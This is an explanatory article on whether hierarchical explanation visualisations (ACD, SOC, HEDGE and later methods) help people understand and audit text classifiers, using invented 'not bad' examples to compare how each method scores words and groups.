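# Do hierarchical explanation visualisations help people understand and audit text classifiers?

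## What an explanation of a text classifier shows, and what understanding one would mean

A text classifier is a model that assigns text one of a fixed set of labels. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels reviews as positive or negative, and a spam filter labels messages as spam or not spam. The model outputs a number for each label, usually a probability, and the label with the highest number becomes the decision. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why one made a decision by reading the numbers inside it. Researchers have therefore built tools that attach an explanation to each decision. Some of these tools produce hierarchical explanations, which are layered pictures that show scores for a text's single words, then its phrases and clauses, and finally the whole text. The people who build these tools say the pictures help people understand why a model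 made a decision and notice when the reasons were bad.

Text classifiers make or inform many decisions. The blogging site Tumblr uses spam classifiers and machine-learning classification alongside human moderators, according to Automattic's *Digital Services Act* page. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) deals with models that sort legal documents, where the reason for a prediction can matter as much as its correctness. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that online platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU had appealed through the platforms' own channels. This is not an error rate for text classifiers, because it covers only appealed decisions and includes every kind of moderation, human and automated. The number of appeals does suggest how often users want to know why a post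 was removed.

### One score per word

A flat explanation, the simplest kind, gives each word one attribution score, which measures how much that word pushed the model towards its predicted label. It usually shows the scores as coloured highlighting over the text. Three ways of computing the scores are common.

Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a version of it to find words that a sentiment model handled badly. Some words got negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. For example, erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive review, moved the model towards the right answer.

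LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), deletes many random subsets of the words instead of one word at a time. It records the classifier's output for each shortened copy, then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights in that sum are the words' scores, and LIME keeps only a few words so that a person can take them in.

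Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. If words are added one by one to an empty text, each word's contribution is the change in the output when it is added. That change depends on which words are already there, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used method SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They stressed the convenient property that the scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

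Flat scores can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the phrase "not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1, and an empty text 0.5. Leave-one-out scores each word by how far the probability drops when that word is deleted. Deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.8. Deleting "bad" lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.5. That score makes "bad" look like solid evidence that the review is positive, even though "bad" alone gets a lower probability than an empty text.

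Neither the model nor the explanation is broken when "bad" appears in the colour of praise, because the model is less confident without the word. A reader will probably suspect that one of them is, since the single number doesn't show that "bad" helps only because "not" stands in front of it.

Shapley values reduce the puzzle but don't remove it. Adding "bad" first changes the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, and adding it second changes it from 0.4 to 0.9. The two changes, −0.4 and +0.5, average to 0.05, which is close to zero but still positive. A LIME-style fit to the same four texts would give scores between the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores, because it gives the full phrase more weight than the empty text. The last row of the table compares each word on its own with the empty text.

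| Way of scoring (invented numbers) | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Word alone, against the empty text | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Every row correctly describes the same imaginary model. Each word alone lowers the probability of a positive verdict, but the two together raise it by 0.4 over the empty text. Two numbers, one per word, cannot convey all of this.

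The same problem occurs outside toy examples. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the opposite case, "not interesting", where deleting "interesting" makes the text less negative, so the word counts as negative evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a related gap in automated fact-checking. Highlighting "Rodney" as an important word does not show the reader that the name in the claim supports the verdict because it matches the name in the evidence.

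### Scores in layers

A hierarchical explanation keeps the word scores and adds scores for groups of words. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) shows these scores as rows of coloured blocks, with blue for positive, white for neutral and red for negative. The bottom row has one block for each word of the review. In the rows above, neighbouring blocks merge into longer phrases, each with its own colour, until the top row shows the whole text and the model's prediction. In the paper's toy example, "not very good", the words "very" and "good" first merge into a strongly positive block, which turns negative when "not" joins it.

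Each group can be scored by comparing the classifier's output for that group alone with its output for the empty text. With the invented numbers above, the picture of "not bad" would then have a pale red block for "not" and a darker red one for "bad" in the bottom row, and a single blue block above them. The reader can see the row where the colour flips, which the flat scores did not show.

Methods differ in their colour schemes and in how they build the hierarchy. Jin and colleagues reverse the colours, so that red is positive and blue negative, which makes pictures harder to compare across papers. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, a top-down method that starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the words interact least. One example is the phrase "a waste of good performance",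 which a classifier had labelled negative. LIME's flat explanation picks out "waste". In the HEDGE picture, the highest-scoring group is "waste of good", and a reader can see how the rest of the phrase overrides the positive word "good".

A hierarchical explanation gives the reader more to look at than a flat one. A flat explanation of a 20-word review has 20 scores, while a HEDGE hierarchy for the same review takes 19 splits and produces 39 scored groups, counting the whole text, spread over 20 rows. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of words in a LIME explanation because people can only take in so much, and that concern is greater for hierarchies. Finding out whether the added layers are worth the effort of reading them requires studying readers, not just the visualisations.

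Most of these visualisations explained small models. Singh and colleagues explained image classifiers and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, which classified sentences from film reviews with 86.2% accuracy. Chen and colleagues also used film reviews, with an LSTM, a simple convolutional network and BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018. Jin and colleagues used an LSTM and BERT on two sets of reviews and on one task outside sentiment, labelling relations between people and organisations named in a sentence. Most of the evidence on hierarchical explanations therefore comes from models that judge whether a film review is favourable. This is an easy setting, because nearly every reader already knows what the answer should be.

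### Accurate or merely convincing

Readers who know the right answer also tend to have an idea of what a good explanation of it would look like, so they can confuse an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. In the "not bad" table, the leave-one-out score of 0.5 for "bad" looks wrong, but it accurately reports what deleting the word does to this model. A highlighter that always marked "bad" in red would be plausible even if the classifier ignored the word.

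Jacovi and Goldberg consider the confusion dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that reads well but misdescribes the model. The judge would then mistake the stated grounds for the real ones, in a setting where the grounds have legal consequences.

They also argue that asking people whether an explanation is good cannot establish faithfulness. If people could tell how the model had reached its decision, they would not need the explanation, so their approval measures plausibility. Better performance at a task does not establish faithfulness either. Their example is a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so they get better at knowing when to rely on the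 model, even though the highlights contain nothing true about how it works.

The example is extreme, as its authors admit, but it means a study could find that hierarchical pictures help people and still not show whether the grouping of words in them contributed.

Measuring faithfulness without people is also difficult, although the term now has a fairly stable meaning. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and prove that three standard measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

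### What "helps people understand" could mean

Besides faithfulness and plausibility, Sun lists a third property, utility, which is whether the explanation helps users achieve their goals. Utility alone doesn't settle what it means for a visualisation to aid understanding, because users have different goals. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines understanding something as having one or more of a range of abilities, from recognising it to designing it. Under that definition, a claim that a visualisation "helps people understand" needs to name the ability it supports. Four abilities matter for text classifiers.

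The weakest sense of understanding is liking or trusting the visualisation. This is easy to ask about, and Jin and colleagues had people rank explanations by how much each inclined them to trust the model. But Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, caution that feeling that you know something can differ from knowing it, and that it may be possible to manipulate trust regardless of how accurate the predictions are.

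A reader might instead be able to recall the model's reasons. Someone who has studied the "not bad" picture could report that the model scored each word as criticism and the pair as praise. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) calls this comprehension, or "knowing that", and distinguishes it from "knowing how" to do or decide something. Recall requires the reader to decode the colours correctly, but the picture need not be faithful to the model, since people can remember a false account too.

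Predicting the model's behaviour requires more. For example, a person would have to say whether the imaginary classifier will call "not terrible" positive, and whether it will do the same for "not good". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they tested whether several kinds of explanation improved such predictions. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. This is direct evidence that liking an explanation is different from being able to predict the model's behaviour with it.

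Finally, a reader might find the model's faults, which is the purpose of an audit. In a well-known case from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME's coloured words showed a fault that the accuracy figure did not. The classifier was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message headers and have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

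That discovery took only a flat explanation, because the fault was in single words. A hierarchy should be more useful when the fault is in a combination of words. If a model had learned that "not" followed by any harsh adjective means praise, it would get "not bad" right but might well call "not only bad but dull" positive. A flat explanation of the second phrase would show an auditor some odd word scores. With a hierarchy, the auditor might see "not only bad" turn blue as a block and know what to test next, though whether real auditors do this is a separate question.

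### Three views of what counts as evidence

Researchers disagree about how to show that hierarchical explanations are useful. Some think the visualisations are sufficient evidence, because a reader who sees a negation flip the colour of a phrase can tell that the explanation has captured something. Others accept only tests on people, because they take human understanding to mean what people can do after seeing the visualisation. A third group relies mainly on automatic scores, which check an explanation directly against the model and so keep human taste out of the result.

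In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) similarly found that much of the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this was reasonable as a first check but too loose for comparing methods. They distinguished experiments in which people do real or simplified tasks from evaluations that use a formal measure as a proxy for explanation quality. They thought these measures were most appropriate once experiments on people had validated them.

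Most papers on explainable AI don't report testing explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable and interpretable AI. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study of some kind. A keyword search will miss studies described in other words, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the share would be only about 7%.

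## The case that hierarchies help because they show how words combine

The argument for hierarchical explanations starts from how classifiers work, so proponents can make it without running an experiment on readers. Modern text classifiers respond to combinations of words, which a flat explanation cannot show. Any text contains too many combinations to list, so a method has to select a few. A hierarchy selects combinations that a reader can follow from single words up to the classifier's decision. Proponents conclude that a reader who has followed the hierarchy understands the decision better than one who has seen only coloured words.

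In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) see an LSTM's ability to capture how words interact as the main reason to use one. An explanation that omits these interactions therefore omits the reason for choosing the model. On a set of film reviews, their LSTM reached 87.2% accuracy, while a simpler model that adds up the words of a review and ignores their order reached 83.2%. The gap is only four points, so adding up words is enough for most film reviews, but people are more likely to want an explanation for the others.

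Murdoch and colleagues argue against flat scores using phrases such as "used to be my favorite" in a negative review. In a simple additive model, "favorite" is more positive than 93% of words, but four flat methods scored it as neutral or strongly negative. They conclude that a flat score mixes a word's own effect with information from the rest of the text in an unspecified way.

Hierarchies also reduce the number of phrases a person has to consider. A 20-word review contains 210 phrases of neighbouring words, or 1,048,575 groups if the words need not be neighbours. A HEDGE visualisation of the review shows 39 phrases. Singh and colleagues observed that earlier methods could score any phrase a user chose but left the user to find the phrases worth scoring. They cite work in psychology and philosophy suggesting that people prefer simple but informative explanations, and they present the hierarchy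 as a way to provide both qualities. However, people may prefer an explanation without understanding the classifier better, and that older work did not study visualisations of classifiers.

The argument also depends on the chosen groups being the ones that mattered to the classifier. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) acknowledge this in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, writing that methods which score groups as well as words produce a great deal of extra detail, and that making sure this detail reflects the model correctly is important and hard. How well it does so depends on how each algorithm scores groups and chooses which ones to show.

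### Contextual decomposition and ACD

A neural network processes a text in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a function that squashes or clips them. Contextual decomposition, the method of Murdoch and colleagues, splits each number at every layer into two parts that add up to the original, one for what a chosen phrase contributes by itself and one for everything else. The phrase's part at the last layer, before the network converts its output to probabilities, is the phrase's attribution score.

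Multiplying by fixed weights is easy to split because the weights apply to each part separately. An LSTM also multiplies some of its internal numbers by each other, and this is one of the places where words interact. Suppose it multiplies 5 by 5, where the phrase contributes 2 to the first number and 1 to the second, and the rest of the text contributes 3 and 4. The product of 25 then breaks into 2 × 1 = 2 from the phrase alone, 3 × 4 = 12 from the rest alone, and 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11 from the two together. Contextual decomposition credits the phrase with the 2 and puts the other 23 in the second part. The score for "not bad" therefore includes the interaction between "not" and "bad" but excludes their interactions with words elsewhere in the review.

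The output of a nonlinear function can't be split exactly between a phrase and the rest of the text. The method instead averages how much the phrase's part changes the function's output when the rest of the text is present and when it is absent. This average is a Shapley value for two players, the phrase and the rest of the text. Because of such steps, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the decomposition as an approximation that cannot compute exactly how much particular words affect the predicted label.

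Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) produces the rows of coloured blocks in Singh and colleagues' paper. It extends the splitting rules to other kinds of network, including the convolutional ones that classify images, and then builds a hierarchy from the bottom up. It first scores every word, then selects the highest-scoring words and any that come close, and adds them to the diagram. For each selected word, it forms new candidates by attaching the next word to the left or right, and it ranks each candidate by how much its score exceeds that of the group it grew from. It repeats the selection until it has used every word.

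That ranking measures interaction only loosely, because it doesn't subtract the new word's own score. In the "not bad" example, the invented classifier gave a positive probability of 0.9 to "not bad", 0.4 to "not", 0.1 to "bad" and 0.5 to an empty text. Relative to the empty text, "not bad" scores 0.4, "bad" scores −0.4 and "not" scores −0.1. Adding "not" to "bad" therefore raises the score by 0.8. If the words did not interact, it would have lowered the score by 0.1, so the interaction accounts for 0.9. Because the ranking does not separate a word's own score from its interaction, a strongly positive word can join a neutral neighbour early even if the two do not interact.

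### Scoring a phrase apart from its neighbours

Jin and colleagues identified two properties that a score needs before a hierarchy built from it can show how words combine. The first is non-additivity, which means that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. The second is context independence, which means that a phrase gets the same score whatever text surrounds it. This second requirement is less obvious, because an explanation is meant to describe one particular text.

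In the invented example, the effect of combining "not" and "bad" is the phrase's score of 0.4 minus the scores of the two words. The result therefore depends entirely on how the words were scored.

| How the single words get their scores (invented numbers) | "not" | "bad" | 0.4 minus both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone, against the empty text | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
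| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

Scoring each word alone and subtracting both scores from the pair's total shows that the combination adds 0.9 towards a positive verdict. Shapley values always add up to that total, so subtracting them leaves zero and hides the interaction. Each word's leave-one-out score already includes the interaction, so subtracting both scores removes it twice and reverses its sign, which makes the two words appear to counteract each other.

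According to Jin and colleagues, contextual decomposition fails this requirement because its rule for nonlinear functions uses the contribution from the rest of the text. ACD replaces that rule but still depends on context in another way. It divides any constant that a layer adds between the phrase and the rest of the text, in proportion to the sizes of their contributions, so changing the surrounding text changes the phrase's share.

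Their remedy is to score the phrase in many contexts and take the average. In SOC (sampling and occlusion), a small language model trained on the same kind of text proposes replacements for the words around the phrase. For each set of replacements the algorithm runs the classifier twice, once with the phrase in place and once with blank padding symbols instead of it. With K sets of replacements, the score is

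score(phrase) = (1/K) × sum over k of [ s(phrase, context k) − s(padding, context k) ]

where s is the classifier's output for the label before conversion to a probability, and context k is the text with the kth set of replacements around the phrase. The authors replaced 10 neighbouring words and drew 20 samples, so each phrase costs 40 runs of the classifier. A full hierarchy for a 20-word review, with its 39 groups, costs 1,560. SCD (sampling and contextual decomposition) applies the same averaging inside the network, to the curved functions of contextual decomposition. SCD needs access to the network's internal numbers, while SOC needs only its outputs.

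In SOC, most of the sampled neighbours of "bad" would be something other than "not", so the word would be scored as criticism, as a reader expects. But the score then describes how "bad" usually affects the prediction in texts like this one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence turns the task into explaining the model's average behaviour. Someone who wants to know what "bad" did in this particular review has to work it out from the colour of the larger blocks.

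SOC and SCD also don't determine which groups to show. For film reviews, the groups came from a grammatical analysis included with the dataset, and for the other task they came from ACD's upward procedure. The colours in the film-review pictures therefore come from the classifier, but the tree comes from English grammar, so finding "not" and "bad" under the same branch is not evidence that the classifier joined them.

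### Cutting the text where words interact least

HEDGE, by Chen and colleagues, groups words using the classifier's outputs, without access to the network's internals. The algorithm starts with the whole text and measures, for every place it could cut the text in two, how strongly the two parts interact. It cuts where the interaction is lowest and scores both pieces. It then considers every possible cut in all the remaining pieces, again makes the one with the lowest interaction, and repeats this until only single words are left. Words that depend on each other should stay together longest.

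The interaction between two spans A and B compares four versions of the text:

interaction(A, B) = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

Here f is the classifier's probability for the label it predicted for the full text, with padding symbols replacing any words left out. If A and B had separate effects, adding A would change the probability by the same amount with or without B, and the four terms would sum to zero. For "not bad" they sum to 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9, as in the first row of the table above. This is very large for a probability that ranges from 0 to 1.

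Other words in the review can change the result, so HEDGE repeats the calculation with different sets of neighbouring spans present and takes a weighted average. Including every other span would require a number of runs that doubles with each span, and the authors therefore use only the nearest ones. If M counts A, B and the neighbours, a set of k neighbours gets the weight

weight(k) = k! × (M − k − 2)! / (M − 1)!

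The paper uses two neighbours, so M is 4. The weights are 1/3 with neither neighbour present, 1/6 with each one alone and 1/3 with both. Suppose "not bad" stands between two words of praise, and its interaction is 0.9 without them, 0.6 with either one and 0.3 with both. The weighted average is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The interaction falls as the words of praise are included because they make the classifier nearly certain, so the phrase can add little probability.

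HEDGE cuts a text where the interaction score is lowest, so it will cut at a negative score before a score of zero. This causes a problem that the paper does not discuss. Suppose "not bad" occurs in a review that the same classifier calls negative. The formula now uses the probability of "negative", and the phrase scores 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.9. The two words depend on each other exactly as much as before, but the rule treats their interaction as the weakest, so HEDGE will tend to separate them early. Phrases that count against the classifier's prediction are often the ones an auditor most wants to see intact.

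For the colours, HEDGE uses a second and simpler number. It gives the classifier one span alone, with padding everywhere else, and subtracts the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the predicted one:

importance(span) = f(predicted label) − f(strongest other label)

"Not bad" scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, "bad" scores −0.8 and "not" scores −0.2. A score of zero means the two labels are equally likely. An empty text scores zero in this example, but real classifiers can favour one label even when the text is empty. If this classifier gave an empty text a 0.7 probability of being positive, a meaningless word that left the probability at 0.7 would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and appear to be positive.

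A HEDGE picture shows only the importance scores, not the interaction values that determine the order of the cuts. A reader has to infer that "not" and "bad" interact from seeing two red blocks beneath a blue one.

### Groups that skip over words

ACD and HEDGE group words only if they are next to each other. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, call this the connecting rule and reject it. They point out that BERT and its successors compute the relations between all the words of a text in parallel, so nothing in the network favours adjacent words. Many tasks also require the model to connect distant words. In one of their tasks, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the decisive words can be in different sentences, such as "has a" in one and "available" in the other. The connecting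 rule allows those words to be grouped only if the group also includes every word between them.

Their method builds upwards and at each step merges the two groups that interact most, wherever they are. It can start from any flat method that gives attribution scores. The interaction is the amount by which each group's score changes when the other group is gone:

interaction(A, B) = |score(A) − score(A without B)| + |score(B) − score(B without A)|

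With leave-one-out as the flat method, "bad" scores 0.5 next to "not" and −0.4 without it, a change of 0.9. "Not" goes from 0.8 to −0.1, also a change of 0.9, so the total is 1.8. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, proves that the four-term formula is a special case of its own formula, which explains the agreement with HEDGE. The vertical bars discard the sign, so "not bad" also gets 1.8 in a negative review, which avoids the problem with HEDGE's cuts.

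Groups that skip over words do not fit into an ordinary hierarchy, where each row shows the whole review in its normal order, divided into fewer and longer pieces than the row before. Ju and colleagues therefore show only the newly merged group in each row, with its score. A reader has to find the scattered words in the text, remember which groups already exist and read fragments such as "available, has, a". They acknowledge that continuous phrases suit people's reading habits. In their deletion tests, groups free to skip words did better than adjacent ones. They ran no human study because they believe that only a very large one would give stable results, so they have measured the gain in fidelity but not the loss of legibility.

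A little evidence suggests that readers care how a method groups words. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people choose the groups themselves. Ten participants used it to build explanations, and four experts then compared these with the output of two automatic methods. In 64% of the comparisons, the experts rated the human-made explanation the most helpful. Although four raters is a very small sample, the result suggests that automatic grouping does not fully meet readers' needs. It does not show that the human groups describe the model any better, because people may choose groups that make sense to them whether or not the model treats those words as a unit.

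*PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to be fast while still allowing groups to skip words. It maps the words of a text into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that can hold branching trees with little distortion. Two extra sets of trained weights arrange the words, one by their relation to the labels and the other by their place in the sentence's grammar. The algorithm combines the distances between words with a contribution score for each word and links the words into a tree, closest first. On Yelp reviews it took 2.2 seconds per text, compared with about 16 and 20 seconds for the two versions of Ju and colleagues' method and 70 for HEDGE.

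Some of the speed comes from a shortcut in computing the contribution scores. The paper presents the scores as estimates of Shapley values but computes them by leave-one-out, which deletes one word from the full text. The two methods can give widely different results, as in the "not bad" example. Setting the grammar component's weight to zero for the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?" removed "center" from one group and added "the", even though the classifier had not changed. At least part of this tree therefore describes English grammar, as with the film-review pictures of Jin and colleagues.

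### Why two methods draw different trees for one decision

All these methods are meant to show how a classifier combined the words of a single text, but they can group the same words differently. The table lists the main choices.

| Method | What a group's score measures | How the groups form | Neighbouring words only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | The group's own part of the network's numbers | Upwards, one adjacent word at a time | Yes |
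| SOC | Fall in output when padding replaces the group, averaged over sampled contexts | From a grammatical tree, or upwards as in ACD | Yes |
| HEDGE | Lead of the predicted label when the group stands alone | Downwards, cutting at the lowest interaction | Yes |
| Ju and colleagues | Leave-one-out or LIME score | Upwards, merging the strongest interaction | No |
| Poincaré method | Leave-one-out score plus learned distances | Upwards, linking the closest words | No |

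Every method that removes words must either replace them or close the gap. HEDGE replaces them with padding symbols because these take little compute. But a text made mostly of padding is unlike the classifier's training data, so the classifier's output for it may be arbitrary. If "bad" scored 0.3 when surrounded by padding, instead of the 0.1 it scores alone, the interaction in "not bad" would drop from 0.9 to 0.7, and another pair of words could overtake it. Chen and colleagues mention filling the gaps with random words from the dataset and averaging the results instead, which requires many more runs. When Jin and colleagues compared sampled words with padding for the context around a phrase, sampling gave scores that agreed better with human ratings of the phrases. This makes the sampled scores more plausible, but it doesn't show which scores describe the classifier more faithfully.

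Considering more neighbouring words lets a method capture more interactions but takes more computation. Jin and colleagues found that resampling more words improved their scores at first and then stopped helping, which they took to confirm that words rarely interact with distant words. Ju and colleagues hold that distant interactions matter. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is based on short film reviews, where a negation usually stands close to the word it negates. The argument for distant interactions is strongest for tasks that compare two sentences, since the relevant words are in different sentences.

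The tree can also depend on whether the algorithm builds it upwards from single words or downwards from the whole text. Under HEDGE's formula, both directions provably give the same tree for a three-word text, but the trees can differ for four or more words. Chen and colleagues tried both on "a waste of good performance". Building upwards joined "waste" and "good" only in the top row, while cutting downwards produced "waste of good" halfway. They explain that estimates of interaction are least reliable in the bottom row, which contains the most pieces, and that an upward method carries its early mistakes into every later row. This explanation is reasonable, but they illustrate it with a single example, and they prefer the downward tree because it groups the words as a person would.

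Even the choice of flat method can change the tree. Ju and colleagues get different hierarchies from leave-one-out and LIME, and they consider this proper because the scores mean different things. That is a fair defence of each picture on its own technical terms, but the pictures are harder to use for anyone who doesn't know what the scores measure, and the coloured blocks don't show this.

### Interactions in large language models

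Work on interactions has since moved to larger models and longer texts, and it supports the first step of the proponents' argument. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Flat methods give "never" and "fails" a positive score each and miss that the words are positive only as a pair. Earlier methods for measuring interactions directly could handle only about 20 words, because they checked every combination up to a given size, and the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the length of the input (AIhub, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, 2026). SPEX handles about 1,000 words or other pieces of input. It assumes that only a few interactions matter, hides carefully chosen sets of words, and works out from the changes in output which interactions caused them, much as an error-correcting code locates the damaged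 bits in a message.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the computation needed to find these interactions to about a tenth by using the fact that when a group of words matters, smaller groups inside it usually matter too. The researchers listed the strongest interactions in a set of examples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They then removed one member from each interaction in turn and found that the remaining group was also on the list more than 80% of the time. They call this structure hierarchical. It helps methods that build upwards, since a method that finds "never fails" first has a good chance of reaching any larger group that contains it.

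This is weaker support for drawing a tree, because the interactions that ProxySPEX finds can overlap. In a tree, two groups must either be nested or share no words. If "never fails" and "fails to impress" both mattered, a tree would have to leave one of them out. Long texts also need many interactions. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, Butler and colleagues needed about 200 to reproduce the model's behaviour as well as their full analysis did. A HEDGE hierarchy for the shortest of those reviews would have 511 blocks. A person could not take in either at a glance, so the promise of a simple but informative picture looks realistic mainly for single sentences.

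The same work measures how much information flat scores lose. On three language tasks and one with captioned images, scores that included interactions predicted the model's output on partly hidden inputs roughly 15 to 25% better than additive scores. The additive scores also stopped improving as the researchers collected more data, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. The loss is therefore real, but a tree of neighbouring phrases is only one way to recover some of the information. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) proposes another, which keeps the flat score but divides it into the word's own effect and the influence of each other word. For "bad" in the invented example, the puzzling leave-one-out score of 0.5 could split into −0.4 from the word itself and 0.9 from "not". This would give a reader the information the tree is meant to provide, in one line and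 without any grouping.

Negation, the proponents' favourite example, still causes trouble for the newest models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Across eight models, between 37% and 71% of the answers stayed the same, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The study used open-ended questions rather than classification, but its results show that it is still worth checking how a model combines "not" with other words.

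The researchers also traced how the negation acts inside the models. In the model they studied most closely, very little of the effect of "not" passed directly to the point where the model forms its answer. Most of it passed through other words, such as "the capital of". A hierarchical explanation can show that "not" and "bad" jointly changed the output, but not how their effect reached it. Butler and colleagues also leave that question to other kinds of research.

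Some faults with negation can be found without a hierarchy. If the invented classifier ignored "not", it would give "not bad" the same 0.1 as "bad", and "not" alone the same 0.5 as an empty text. The interaction would be 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0, and a hierarchy would show "not bad" in the same red as "bad". A flat explanation would already reveal the fault by showing "not" with a score of zero.

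## The case for caution about persuasive examples

Papers on hierarchical explanations usually introduce them with one or two pictures that make immediate sense. A sceptic who accepts that classifiers combine words, and that flat scores hide this, can still object that such pictures prove very little. A picture may misdescribe the classifier, and even an accurate one may teach readers nothing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that an evocative graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not it is faithful. They consider intuition essential for building understanding, and object only to leaving it unchecked.

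### Three published examples

Singh and colleagues use a negative film review, which their LSTM misclassified as positive, to show how ACD can diagnose a mistake. The visualisation shows "a great ensemble cast" as a positive block and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as a negative one, as a reader would expect. The colour is wrong only where the two blocks merge. Singh and colleagues infer that the LSTM has wrongly learned a positive interaction between the phrases, and say that earlier methods could not have detected this.

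The colours alone do not establish an interaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first phrase scores 3 and the second −2. An LSTM that simply added them would give the merged block a positive score of 1. To find an interaction, a reader has to compare the merged block's score with the sum of its parts, which is hardly possible from shades of blue and red. If the LSTM did just add the scores, its fault would be weighting one phrase too heavily, and someone repairing it would have to look at how it scores that phrase rather than how it combines the two.

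Chen and colleagues compare HEDGE with ACD on a negative review that contains the words "bravura exercise in emptiness", which an LSTM had labelled positive. HEDGE shows "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative. It also shows "in emptiness" turning positive when combined with "bravura exercise", which Chen and colleagues conclude explains the LSTM's mistake. ACD gives "bravura" and "emptiness" the opposite colours, which Chen and colleagues call incorrect, and shows no such flip.

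They seem to judge correctness here by what the words mean in English. But the LSTM had misread this review, so it may not have treated "emptiness" as criticism. The two methods also measure different things. HEDGE runs a word through the classifier by itself, while ACD tracks the word's share of the numbers inside the network. Both pictures could accurately show what their methods measure, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

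The third example compares two classifiers on a positive review containing "not a bad". BERT labels the review correctly, but an LSTM labels it negative. In BERT's HEDGE picture, "not a bad" appears as a block at the first step. In the LSTM's picture, "not" and "bad" do not combine, and "bad" pushes the prediction towards negative. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT captured the key phrase, that the LSTM missed the interaction, and that pictures like these help people understand the models' decisions. An appendix repeats the contrast with "never fails".

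This is the most convincing of the three stories, but the difference could also come from how HEDGE splits text. HEDGE tends to split a phrase early when the phrase counts against the predicted label, as "not a bad" would for an LSTM that classified the review as negative. An LSTM that handled the negation well but gave too much weight to something else in the review could therefore produce much the same arrangement of blocks. The "never fails" pair has the same weakness, because the LSTM wrongly predicted "negative" there too.

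### What an example can establish

Examples still have uses. The "great ensemble cast" picture shows that ACD can produce a tree in which an error first appears at a particular merge. The "bravura" comparison refutes the idea that hierarchical methods always agree about a prediction, since one counterexample is enough. The "not a bad" pair suggests a hypothesis about LSTMs and negation worth testing. All three teach newcomers how to read the display, which they could not learn from a formula.

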